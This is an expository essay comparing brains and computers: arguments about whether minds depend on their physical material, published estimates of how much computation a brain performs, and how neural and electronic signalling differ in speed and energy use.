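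The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose rejects the assumption that a computer can do everything a brain does. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent and sufficiently rich set of mechanical rules for proving statements about arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Penrose argues that a mathematician can nevertheless see that the statement is true, and so is not just following those rules. Because he thinks this holds for any such set of rules, he concludes that human understanding is not computation.

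Turing answered an earlier version of this objection in 1950. He agreed that every particular machine has such limits, but replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of them. He added that a person might outwit one machine without outwitting all machines.

A more specific reply is that a mathematician can't draw Penrose's conclusion without knowing that the rules are consistent, because Gödel's statement is guaranteed to be true only if they are. It may be reasonable to claim this knowledge for a short list of axioms, but if a mathematician's brain follows rules, there are billions of them, and nobody could write them down or check them. The rules might also be slightly inconsistent, since mathematicians make mistakes. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct their mistakes and that their considered conclusions are sound, but this assumes the reliability that his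 critics question.

Penrose also needs a physical process that no computer can simulate, and known physics doesn't clearly provide one. He expects a future theory combining quantum mechanics and gravity to describe one. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that neurons use such a process in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside the cell. In 2000 Max Tegmark calculated that the brain's warmth would destroy the necessary quantum states within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, ten billion times shorter than the millisecond scale on which neurons fire. Hameroff and two colleagues recalculated and got 10 to 100 microseconds, still less than a millisecond.

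Even if Penrose is right, his argument applies to digital computers, not to every material other than neurons. If brains use undiscovered physics, engineers could try to build a device that uses it too.

### Thagard's argument from energy

The philosopher Paul Thagard raised a different objection in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022). His argument has four steps:

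1. Information processing in the real world depends on energy.
2. Energy depends on the material.
3. So information processing depends on the material.
4. So substrate independence is false.

To support the first step, Thagard contrasts Turing's imaginary machine with real systems, which need energy to sense, process and act. Their energy supply is limited and acquiring it takes resources, so they need to use it efficiently. He also argues that a change in the amount of energy can produce a qualitative change. For example, an animal that gets too little food dies. He also accepts the theory that cooking let human ancestors get more energy from their food, which allowed them to evolve larger brains and eventually language.

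For the second step, he points out that neurons run on glucose from the blood while chips run on electricity, and that the two use energy very differently. Chip design also matters, since some chips that imitate neurons use less energy than conventional ones for the same task.

Thagard admits that his argument is not strictly deductive, because "depends on" may not carry over from one step to the next. For example, whether a commuter gets to work depends on her car having energy, and the form of that energy depends on the kind of car, but she can get to work in either a petrol car or an electric one. He concludes only that substrate independence fails in important real cases, and he does not think AI is impossible. *Life as Plasmas* (2026), however, credits him with falsifying the principle that only a system's organisation matters, not its material.

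Thagard uses "A depends on B" to mean that changes in B cause important changes in A. In that sense his third step is true, since changing the material changes how fast a system works and how much energy it uses. But someone who believes in substrate independence can accept this, because Turing's result was that different machines can carry out the same computation, not that they would need the same time or energy to do it.

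A material that needs more resources to do the same information processing is ruled out only if it needs more than are available. Some materials are easy to rule out. Thagard is surely right that a neural network made of toilet paper would be too slow and fragile to be useful. For silicon, he cites an estimate that an artificial neural network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on conventional computers, as much as a nuclear power plant produces. That is 25 million times the brain's 20 watts. No animal could eat enough to power such a brain, so evolution could not have produced one, but a company with a power plant could run the network.

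Performing the same function in a different material can therefore take more or less energy. In the earlier example of adding a thousand numbers, the processor used far less energy than the person. Thagard's argument gives a good reason to measure the energy each task takes in each material, but not to expect neurons to use less.

### How much has to stay the same

The half-gigawatt estimate is for a computer that imitates a brain-sized network of neurons, which is only one way to get the brain's results. An ordinary computer that simulated a person adding a thousand numbers would use far more energy than the person does, although it could add the numbers directly using almost none. So the energy needed to perform a function on another material depends on how much of the original system has to be reproduced.

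Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, distinguishes two functionalist views of what a machine needs to have a mind like ours. Mainstream functionalists think it needs the same detailed internal organisation as a brain. Input-output functionalists, including Pelczar, require only that it turn the same inputs into the same outputs. Pelczar's standard lets engineers look for a more efficient method, and it is usually the relevant one for efficiency, because people who want a question answered care about the answer rather than how it was produced.

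However, using a different method can also take more resources. Pelczar describes a version of Blockhead, philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, in which a computer controls a human body by searching spreadsheets. The computer finds the current state of the senses in the first column, sends the muscles the instruction in the second, and opens the sheet whose number is in the third. With the right entries, the body would behave exactly as if it still had its brain.

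Such a table would be impossibly large. Even for a conversation of thirty words drawn from a vocabulary of a thousand, there are 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, possible sequences. If only one in a billion made sense, 10⁸¹ would remain, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. This method needs so much storage that no choice of material could make it possible.

### What a digital machine pays for portable software

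Silicon chips differ in how fully they use the properties of their material. Chirimuuta explains this with an arm used for signalling. In a digital code, the arm is either up or down, so it carries one bit. An analogue code uses the arm's angle as the signal. If an observer can read the angle to the nearest degree over half a turn, the arm has about 180 positions and carries about 7.5 bits.

The extra capacity makes the signal vulnerable to noise. If the arm trembles, an observer can still tell whether it is up or down, but not whether it is at 43 or 44 degrees. Adding precision is also difficult. For a single arm to carry ten more bits, an observer would have to read its angle to a thousandth of a degree, whereas a digital system would just use ten more arms. Chirimuuta cites Rahul Sarpeshkar's 1998 comparison, which found that analogue computation can in principle use far less energy and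 far fewer components than digital computation. Digital computation gives much cleaner signals, and the precision that most modern computing requires has justified the extra energy and components.

A digital chip has to keep every voltage within the range that stands for 0 or the range that stands for 1, despite heat and small manufacturing differences. In return, the same program runs on any chip of the same type. According to Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, this is possible because of the instruction set, a list of basic operations that every such chip can perform. A program only specifies which of these operations to combine and in what order, so it doesn't need to refer to the physics of a particular chip.

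The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving up this portability to save energy. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), he imagined cheap analogue hardware in which no two units are quite alike. Each unit would learn by adjusting its connection strengths to suit its own quirks until its output was good, so its learned settings would be useless in any other unit. Hinton called this mortal computation, because the knowledge dies with the hardware. *Mortal Computation* (2023) includes this dependence on hardware in its definition of a mortal computer, which requires software and hardware to be designed together.

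Kleiner sees two ways to understand Hinton's idea. A mortal computation might be an ordinary computation whose details no outside programmer knows. Then someone who measured the hardware accurately enough could run it elsewhere, though perhaps only with great effort. It might instead use physical properties that no Turing machine has, and then a digital copy might be impossible. Hinton's main example, unknown variations in how a unit is connected, fits the first reading better.

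Saving energy on each operation doesn't guarantee a lower total, because every mortal machine has to learn for itself. Suppose training takes a million joules on either kind of machine, and a task then takes 10 joules on a digital machine and 1 joule on a mortal one. If only one machine is needed, the mortal one uses less energy from its first task. If a thousand are needed, the digital machines can share one training run at 1,000 joules each, while each mortal machine spends the full million. A mortal machine must then do 111,000 tasks before its total falls to that of a digital one. (All of these figures are hypothetical.)

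Hinton described the same trade-off in the abstract for a 2023 lecture, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The only way to transfer an analogue machine's knowledge is to train a newer machine to imitate its outputs, which is slow. Digital copies of one network can each train on different data and then average their weight changes. They can also use backpropagation, a learning method that calculates how each weight contributed to an error. Hinton thinks it scales much better than any method yet found for analogue hardware. He concluded that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge, although it needs more energy.

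In the abstract of the University of Bristol's 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton says that digital networks share information millions of times more efficiently than people do. He doesn't specify there which resource they use more efficiently, but it could be time, since speech conveys a few dozen bits per second and a fast network connection carries billions.

### Did evolution tie thought to living cells?

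Chirimuuta argues that human thought cannot feasibly move to a different material because evolution favored the option that used fewer resources. She leaves aside whether such a move is possible in principle. She calls a system practically medium-independent if it has a formal description that accounts for everything the system has been observed to do, and if people can implement that description in a fundamentally different material, such as silicon instead of living cells, with the resources they can reasonably expect to have.

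Digital computers meet both conditions. She thinks that for brains, meeting one condition makes the other harder to meet. Today's artificial neural networks are simple enough to run on silicon, but they leave out the brain's chemical signals and reproduce only some of its abilities. A description that included every relevant molecule might account for all of them, but it would take far too much computing power to run.

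Chirimuuta expects no description in between to succeed, for an evolutionary reason. Natural selection favours nerve cells that waste little energy, and signalling uses the least energy when it relies on what the cells already do. Most signalling within the brain uses local chemical reactions, which need little energy. Spikes need more, and are kept for messages that have to travel far or arrive at a precise time. A portable description has to treat most physical details as irrelevant, which means they carry no information. She argues that evolution would not have left so much capacity unused.

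*Is the mind a program?* adds that evolution had no reason to keep software separate from hardware, because a brain never has to run another brain's program. It compares natural selection to a hurried programmer who adds features by patching existing code until everything depends on everything else.

This argument makes it likely that the brain's way of working is closely tied to its cells, but it is less convincing about efficiency. Chirimuuta's claim that portable systems are inherently less efficient compares two uses of the same material. For example, an arm limited to two positions wastes most of what an arm can do. A portable system could still be more efficient than a specialised one if it were made of a better material, and transistors were never available for evolution to select.

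Dependence on a material can also favour machines. Chirimuuta expects quantum computers to depend on their material in practice, because no classical machine could match their speed on certain problems. A brain couldn't match that speed either.

It is also uncertain how many of the molecular details matter. A reader of the essay objected that leaving ATP out of a simulation might only remove a source of error. Mild fevers and coffee alter the brain's chemistry, yet people can still think, so at least some chemical variation makes little difference to what they can do. Chirimuuta herself cites a 2018 study in which a very simplified model of part of the mouse visual cortex did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. The essay's author replied to the reader that there are so many candidate mechanisms that one of them probably matters.

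Chirimuuta concludes that human-like artificial general intelligence is not feasible on digital hardware. By "human-like" she means that the machine has all human capacities, including consciousness, because it approximates the brain's own algorithms. She allows that artificial neural networks may already have, or may later develop, an alien kind of intelligence. Her conclusion therefore doesn't rule out a machine that does the same tasks as a person by a different method, whether it uses more or less energy.

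She also acknowledges that someone still needs to estimate how much computing it would take to simulate a neural circuit, including its chemistry. The estimate would show whether the obstacle is today's power supply or something closer to a physical impossibility. It depends heavily on the level of detail. A description with one number per synapse has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ entries. A synapse stores roughly a million molecules of its signalling chemical, so tracking each molecule would make the description about a million times longer.

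## How much computation does a biological neuron, or a whole brain, perform?

Researchers estimate how much computation a brain performs by working out how much arithmetic a computer would need to imitate a neuron, then multiplying by the number of neurons or synapses. They can't count the brain's operations directly, because neurons don't work through countable steps as a processor does. Published estimates for a whole human brain range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations per second, mainly because they are based on imitating the brain in different amounts of detail.

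### From a weighted sum to a living cell

The artificial neuron in most of today's networks computes

h = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are inputs, the w's are weights, b is a constant and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, call this a point neuron, because it treats every input as if it arrived at the same spot. With 1,000 inputs it needs 1,000 multiply-accumulates, or about 2,000 FLOP. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number done per second.)

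The formula doesn't include time. In a living neuron, the effect of each spike fades within tens of milliseconds, so two spikes may make the cell fire if they arrive together but not if they arrive a tenth of a second apart.

The formula also leaves out the dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives most of its inputs. In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, Gidon and colleagues (2020) recorded from dendrites in human brain tissue surgically removed from patients. They found a new kind of electrical pulse, which was largest when the input only just reached the threshold and smaller when the input was stronger. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025) explain that this lets a dendrite compute exclusive or (XOR). In a computer model of the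 cell, the dendrite responded to either of two inputs but not to both together.

A single point neuron that fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold θ cannot compute XOR of two inputs that are each 0 or 1. It must stay silent when both inputs are 0, so θ can't be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ are each greater than θ. Their sum is then also greater than θ, so the neuron fires when both inputs are 1, where XOR requires it to stay silent. Three point neurons in two layers can compute XOR, so a single neuron's ability to do so adds little to the count. The recordings came from slices of tissue, and they don't establish that a working brain uses the operation.

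Neurons also release chemicals such as dopamine that spread beyond a single synapse and change how whole groups of cells respond. In artificial networks, backpropagation adjusts every weight according to errors at the network's output, but a biological synapse changes mainly in response to what happens near it, such as recent activity in the two neurons it joins. How the brain could implement backpropagation is an open question, according to *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (2019).

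Computation in the dendrites may not add much to the brain's total. Wu and colleagues took an image-recognition network and gave each neuron several branches, which each computed their own weighted sum and nonlinear function before the neuron added up the results. To keep the total number of weights the same, they halved the number of neurons per layer when each neuron had 4 branches, and quartered it when each had 16. These branched networks recognised images about as well as the original. Earlier research had credited branches with a greater capacity to learn, but Wu and colleagues attribute that largely to the sparse connections in those models. They found that branches instead help by reducing the number of neurons that have to send signals to the next layer.

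If real dendrites work similarly, the number of synapses is a better guide than the number of neurons to how much a brain processes. But the branches in this experiment had no memory and did not respond to the timing of their inputs, so the experiment tested only part of what a dendrite does.

### Imitating one neuron with an artificial network

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, measured a neuron's complexity by the size of the artificial neural network needed to imitate it. They started with a detailed simulation of a large pyramidal neuron from the fifth layer of a rat's cortex, the outer sheet of the brain. They sent it spikes through 1,278 input channels and recorded its voltage and output spikes to the nearest millisecond. Then they trained networks to predict the output from the input.

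The networks needed five to eight layers to do this accurately. A successful one had about 10 million parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers), according to *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023). The threshold for success was a score of 0.991, which means that 99.1% of the time, the network would give a random millisecond containing a spike a higher spike probability than a random millisecond without one.

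Much of the complexity came from NMDA receptors. These let current through only when a chemical signal arrives while the membrane around them is already excited, so neighbouring inputs strengthen each other. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) was enough to match it.

Using 10 million weights once per simulated millisecond takes about 20 million FLOP, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 86 billion neurons, that comes to 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

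Spieler and colleagues suspected that the network was so large because its design didn't suit the task. The network had no memory, so it had to recompute the neuron's state from recent inputs every millisecond. Their Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron keeps a set of numbers that fade at different speeds, as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a cell. At each step, a small network combines the new inputs with these numbers and updates them. The ELM neuron passed the same threshold with about 53,000 parameters. A second version, which first adds up neighbouring inputs along each branch, needed 8,104, over a thousand times fewer than the original network.

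The 10 million parameters were an upper bound, because an accurate imitation shows that the arithmetic it uses is enough, but a smaller imitation may exist. The number of layers partly reflects how poorly a particular type of network suits the task.

Spieler and colleagues also removed or shrank parts of their model to see which ones mattered. The model needed 10 to 20 fading memories, many more than simplified neuron models usually have. It also needed to combine inputs from different branches nonlinearly, although addition was good enough within a branch. The smallest version is given information about which inputs are neighbours on the dendrite, and is less accurate without it. All of these networks imitate a simulation, so they would miss anything the simulation leaves out. The simulated neuron's synapses also stay fixed, so none of the counts includes learning.

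Human neurons may be harder to imitate than rat neurons. Shapira and colleagues report that networks of the same size predicted a simulated human neuron less accurately than a simulated rat neuron, whatever the number of layers. The human dendrites could also produce about 25 independent local spikes at once, compared with 14 in the rat. According to the review, researchers aren't certain that all human neurons produce these local spikes. The comparison used networks without memory, so it doesn't show how large an efficient imitation of a human neuron would have to be. The review shares two authors, London and Segev, with the 2021 study.

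### How detail drives the count

Researchers had been simulating neurons with equations long before they used artificial networks. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described a spike with equations for the currents through sodium and potassium channels in a squid's axon. Eugene Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, counted 120 FLOP for each step of a tenth of a millisecond in this model, or 1,200 FLOP per simulated millisecond. His own model replaces the channels with two short equations:

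v′ = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

u′ = a(bv − u)

Here v is the voltage in millivolts, u is a variable that pulls the voltage back down after a spike, and I is the input. v′ and u′ are the rates of change of v and u per millisecond, and a and b are constants that differ between types of cell. When v reaches 30, the program records a spike, resets v and increases u. The model takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, and Izhikevich reported that it could reproduce all 20 firing patterns on his list.

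The 92-fold difference between the two models is partly due to their different time steps. Skocik and Long (2014) found in *On the Capabilities and Computational Costs of Neuron Models* that the models need about the same amount of computation when both are solved accurately.

Estimates of a whole brain's computation based on the unadjusted published figures differ by a factor of more than a million, if we assume that the artificial networks perform two FLOP per parameter per millisecond.

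| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s for one neuron | FLOP/s for 86 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich | 1.3 × 10⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 × 10⁶ | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| ELM with branches | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| ELM | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 9.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Beniaguev and colleagues' network | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10²¹ |

The Izhikevich and Hodgkin-Huxley figures leave out the work of combining inputs from synapses, which the other three include. The artificial-network figures, however, treat every neuron as a large pyramidal cell. Only about 16 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cortex. Most of the rest are tiny cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and have about four inputs each. For the cortex alone, the ELM with branches gives 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

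### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith (2020) tried to narrow the range in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods.

He prefers the mechanistic method, which adds up the arithmetic needed to imitate the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. He reasons that a process inside a cell can affect performance on a task only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can ignore much of the cell's chemistry.

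The simplest version is the earlier multiplication of synapses by spike rate, with a range of rates in place of the single figure of 0.7:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second

Many older estimates assume that a neuron fires 10 or even 100 times per second. Carlsmith uses a lower rate because of a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie, who estimated that the brain's energy supply could support an average of 0.16 spikes per second in the cortex. According to Lennie, an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, a tighter limit than the 3.1 that Sandberg cites. Recordings often show higher rates, but electrodes may miss cells that rarely fire.

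If a spike only adds a weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, each synaptic operation takes one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100, to cover complications such as the rise and fall of current after each spike. That raises the top of the range to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He adds 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron to determine when it fires, which for about 10¹¹ neurons also comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The upper figure is enough to run a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron.

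This calculation assumes that simulating a synapse takes arithmetic only when the synapse receives a spike. A program that updated every synapse each millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Carlsmith thinks learning probably fits within his range, but he considers it a significant source of uncertainty. He expects chemical modulation and the brain's other signals to add little, because most of them are slower or less precise than spikes. Updating a quantity once per second takes a thousandth of the arithmetic needed to update it every millisecond.

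The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do. In a summary published by Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith uses EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network that takes about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images per second, so matching their pace takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith guesses that matching their accuracy as well would take a hundred times more, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and that people use 1% of their visual cortex for this task. He calls both guesses "very made-up". The visual cortex contains perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the task occupies 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but other plausible values for the two guesses give anything from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷.

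Estimates based on the retina vary even more. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina's function was to detect edges and motion, which he thought would take 10⁹ calculations per second. More recent artificial networks that predict the retina's output suggest 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Moravec's figure scales up to 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain, and the newer figures scale up to 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

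The limit method uses physics to estimate how much arithmetic could be done on the brain's 20 watts. At the Landauer limit, a computer that erased one bit per FLOP could perform about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s on that power. This is not a strict maximum for the brain, because a computation can in theory erase very few bits, but Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more FLOP/s than this.

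The communication method uses the amount of information that moves around the brain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* borrows a supercomputer test that measures traversed edges per second (TEPS), or how many links in a large network a machine can follow each second. It treats each synapse as a link that a spike crosses:

1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

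This is almost the same multiplication as in the mechanistic method, but the conversion to FLOP/s is different. AI Impacts found that eight leading supercomputers could perform about 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. A computer with the brain's TEPS and the same ratio would therefore perform about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

A brain may not have the same balance between communication and arithmetic as a supercomputer, since supercomputer designers have worked hard to make arithmetic fast. The networks in the test also average 32 links per point, compared with thousands per neuron. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, made a rough comparison with an Nvidia V100 chip instead. He judged that the brain's communication was no better than the chip's, which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less for the brain. Carlsmith did not check either estimate in detail.

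Carlsmith finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ below 10%. Both judgements assume that someone has written or trained the right software.

The experts Carlsmith consulted disagreed, partly because some trusted simple models by default and others assumed that more detail mattered until someone showed otherwise. This is hard to settle without a complete working model of any nervous system. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith was writing, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Running 302 Hodgkin-Huxley neurons takes less than 4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, which a phone can manage, so the obstacle at that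 level of detail was a lack of knowledge about the worm.

### Molecules and flashes of light

Much higher estimates usually come from counting smaller parts. In 2002, for example, Thagard arrived at 10²¹ calculations per second by treating proteins as processors. The neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated that simulating the brain's molecules in real time would take 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s. The figure of 10⁴³, from a 2008 study by Sandberg and Bostrom, is for simulating the random behaviour of individual molecules.

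These figures apply to the brain's abilities only if those abilities depend on that much detail. Simulating every air molecule in a bicycle pump would also take enormous amounts of arithmetic, but one multiplication and one division are enough to estimate the pressure when someone pushes the handle slowly.

The physicist Philip Kurian has proposed that neurons also process information in a much faster way, through superradiance. In superradiance, molecules that have absorbed light release it together, more quickly than any of them could alone. Some protein fibres in cells can do this because they contain tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light. These fibres include microtubules, the tiny tubes in Penrose and Hameroff's theory. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (Roeloffs and Tuszynski, 2026) cites Kurian's estimate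 that such fibres may perform 10¹³ operations per second in a cell, compared with 10³ for ordinary spikes. If this were true of every neuron, the brain would perform nearly 10²⁴ operations per second.

Experiments have found evidence for the optical effect. Tryptophan re-emits 12.4% of the light it absorbs when isolated, but 15.7% to 19.5% in microtubules, which suggests that the molecules act together. Roeloffs and Tuszynski also cite a figure of 0.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for the length of a superradiant burst. Heat takes about 10 picoseconds to have an effect, so they argue that the burst could finish before heat disrupted it.

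However, a flash of light is a step in a computation only if it turns an input into a particular output and passes the result on. Measuring how brightly a protein glows doesn't show that its flashes do either. Bursts lasting 0.2 picoseconds could follow one another at most 5 × 10¹² times per second, so the claimed 10¹³ is close to a maximum rate of flashing and doesn't measure how much useful work the cell does. The same is true of the 10³ for ordinary spikes, which is close to the fastest rate at which a neuron could fire.

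The brain doesn't have enough energy for so many flashes, either. A photon of the ultraviolet light that tryptophan absorbs carries about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. If every operation used up one photon, a neuron performing 10¹³ operations per second would need 7 microwatts, about 30,000 times its share of the brain's 20 watts. It would need less if many operations shared one photon, but anyone proposing this would have to explain how the sharing works.

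The effects are also much smaller and briefer than anything neurons are known to respond to. In the experiments that Roeloffs and Tuszynski describe, energy spread about 6.6 nanometres, roughly the length of one building block of a microtubule, and the quantum states lasted up to 5 nanoseconds, or 1/200,000 of a millisecond. To influence behaviour, these states would have to change when a neuron fires or which chemicals it releases. Roeloffs and Tuszynski favour the idea but acknowledge that nobody has tested their complete pathway from microtubules to thought.

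They also suggest that ordinary processing may be too limited to explain some human abilities, such as playing chess, which has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences of moves. But ordinary computers beat the best human players while examining only a tiny fraction of those sequences. There is no good reason yet to include superradiance in estimates of the brain's computation.

### What would be enough

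Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is an estimate of how much computation would let a computer do the brain's tasks, not a count of something that neurons do. He compares it to estimating how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. By studying the steel bridge, a builder might work out that 100,000 bricks would do the same job. This wouldn't tell her the smallest number that would be enough, and it would make little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to.

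The mechanistic method can give an estimate far above the minimum computation a task requires. For example, if a computer chip had a billion transistors that each switched 100 million times per second, imitating every switch with one FLOP would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If the chip performed only 10¹¹ FLOP/s, the estimate would be a million times higher than necessary. Estimates for the brain could be too high for the same reason, especially if many neurons do overlapping work to make up for noise. Christiano expects that for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, a good estimate of the arithmetic needed to imitate the brain would be close to the minimum for those tasks.

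A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s may not be able to run an imitation of a brain. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator released in 2022, reaches about that speed with 16-bit numbers, but its 80 gigabytes of memory are far less than the brain's estimated 59 to 590 terabytes. Even if the H100 could hold that much data, fetching one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second would require 100 terabytes per second, about thirty times what its memory can deliver.

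If imitating the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, as Carlsmith estimates, a computer doing so on 20 watts (20 joules per second) would have to perform 5 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. This requirement is so uncertain that a machine could exceed the lower figure a thousandfold and still fall short of the upper one. It applies only to machines that imitate the brain at the level of detail these estimates assume.

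## How much faster are machines, and what does speed cost?

A count of operations per second doesn't show how long an answer takes, which depends partly on the speed of the parts. Electronic parts are much faster than neurons. Cannell's online essay *Brain Efficiency* compares their upper limits. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times per second (1 kilohertz, or kHz), and the fastest axons carry spikes at about 100 metres per second. Computer clocks tick about a billion times per second (1 gigahertz, or GHz), and signals travel along wires at roughly half the speed of light, or 150 million metres per second. Electronics is about a million times faster on both measures.

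The figures for the brain are peak values. An average neuron fires less than once per second, and many thin axons conduct signals at a metre per second or less.

### Ions and electric fields

A spike moves along an axon in stages. Channels in one stretch of membrane open, and sodium ions flow in and raise the voltage. The change spreads through the salty fluid inside the axon until it opens the channels in the next stretch. Each channel is a protein that has to change shape, which takes a fraction of a millisecond. Charging the membrane ahead also takes time, because the fluid conducts electricity tens of millions of times worse than copper. After a spike, the sodium channels stay blocked for about a millisecond, so the neuron can't fire much more than 1,000 times per second. A chemical synapse typically adds a delay of half a millisecond or more.

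The electrons in a wire also move slowly, but a signal travels much faster because it is a change in the electric field, which pushes on electrons all along the wire almost at once. In a transistor, a field switches a current on or off across a channel only tens of nanometres long, which takes picoseconds. A clock tick lasts much longer because a signal has to pass through a chain of transistors before the next tick. Half the speed of light is too high an estimate for the thinnest wires inside a chip, where electrical resistance can slow signals to perhaps a twentieth of light speed. That is still more than 100,000 times faster than the fastest axon.

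### From fast parts to fast answers

A simple processor that performs a billion operations per second, one per clock tick, would need between 19 hours and 8 days to do the 0.7 × 10¹⁴ to 7 × 10¹⁴ synaptic operations that the brain does in one second. The processor's parts are a million times faster than the brain's, but the brain has at least a hundred trillion synapses working in parallel.

Working in parallel also lets the brain finish a task in very few steps. According to *Artificial Stupidity*, the brain takes up to 100 milliseconds to process a complex image. A neuron needs several milliseconds to collect its inputs and pass on a spike, so the brain can fit in at most a few dozen steps in a row. A 1 GHz processor runs through 100 million clock cycles in the same time, and it needs many of them because it does much less in each.

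Accelerators also work in parallel, and Nvidia's H100 can perform more than 500,000 operations per tick, but only if the data arrive in time. Olin-Ammentorp describes a language model with 10 billion one-byte weights, which fill 10 gigabytes. The H100's fastest memory holds only 34 megabytes, so the weights have to come from its main memory, at up to 3.3 terabytes per second. The chip must read all the weights once for each token it produces for a single user. This takes 3 milliseconds, about the interval between spikes in a rapidly firing neuron, and limits the user to 330 tokens per second. The arithmetic, at two operations per weight, takes about 0.02 milliseconds, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time.

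### Delay and throughput

A system's throughput, the amount of work it finishes per second, can rise without shortening the delay before an answer. Buying a second chip to serve more users doubles throughput but doesn't shorten anyone's wait. In Cannell's example, it would take about a thousand 2021 GPUs to hold a brain-sized network in memory, but each could do enough arithmetic to run it at the brain's speed, so together they could run a thousand copies at once. Those copies could divide up a million X-rays, but they would be much less help with a proof in which each step depends on the one before.

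Published speeds for language models usually exclude the wait before the answer starts, while the model processes the request. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, for example, measures output speed in *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* only after the first chunk arrives. Epoch AI timed the wait and found that it grew more than proportionally with input length for two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

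In May 2026 the chipmaker Cerebras announced that it was running Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, at 981 tokens per second. VentureBeat (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis had verified the speed and that it was 23 times the median for providers of the model. Digital Today reported that a request with 10,000 tokens of input and 500 of output took 5.6 seconds on Cerebras and 163.7 seconds on the official Kimi service. Writing 500 tokens at 981 tokens per second takes about half a second, so most of the 5.6 seconds must have gone to something else, such as reading the input or reasoning about it.

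### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. They work out how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, and count only differences that matter to the task. For an expert typist copying English text at 120 words per minute, the calculation is:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

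A character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable that readers can often guess the next letter. Typists rely on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when the letters are random. How hard they press each key doesn't count as information here, because it doesn't change the text.

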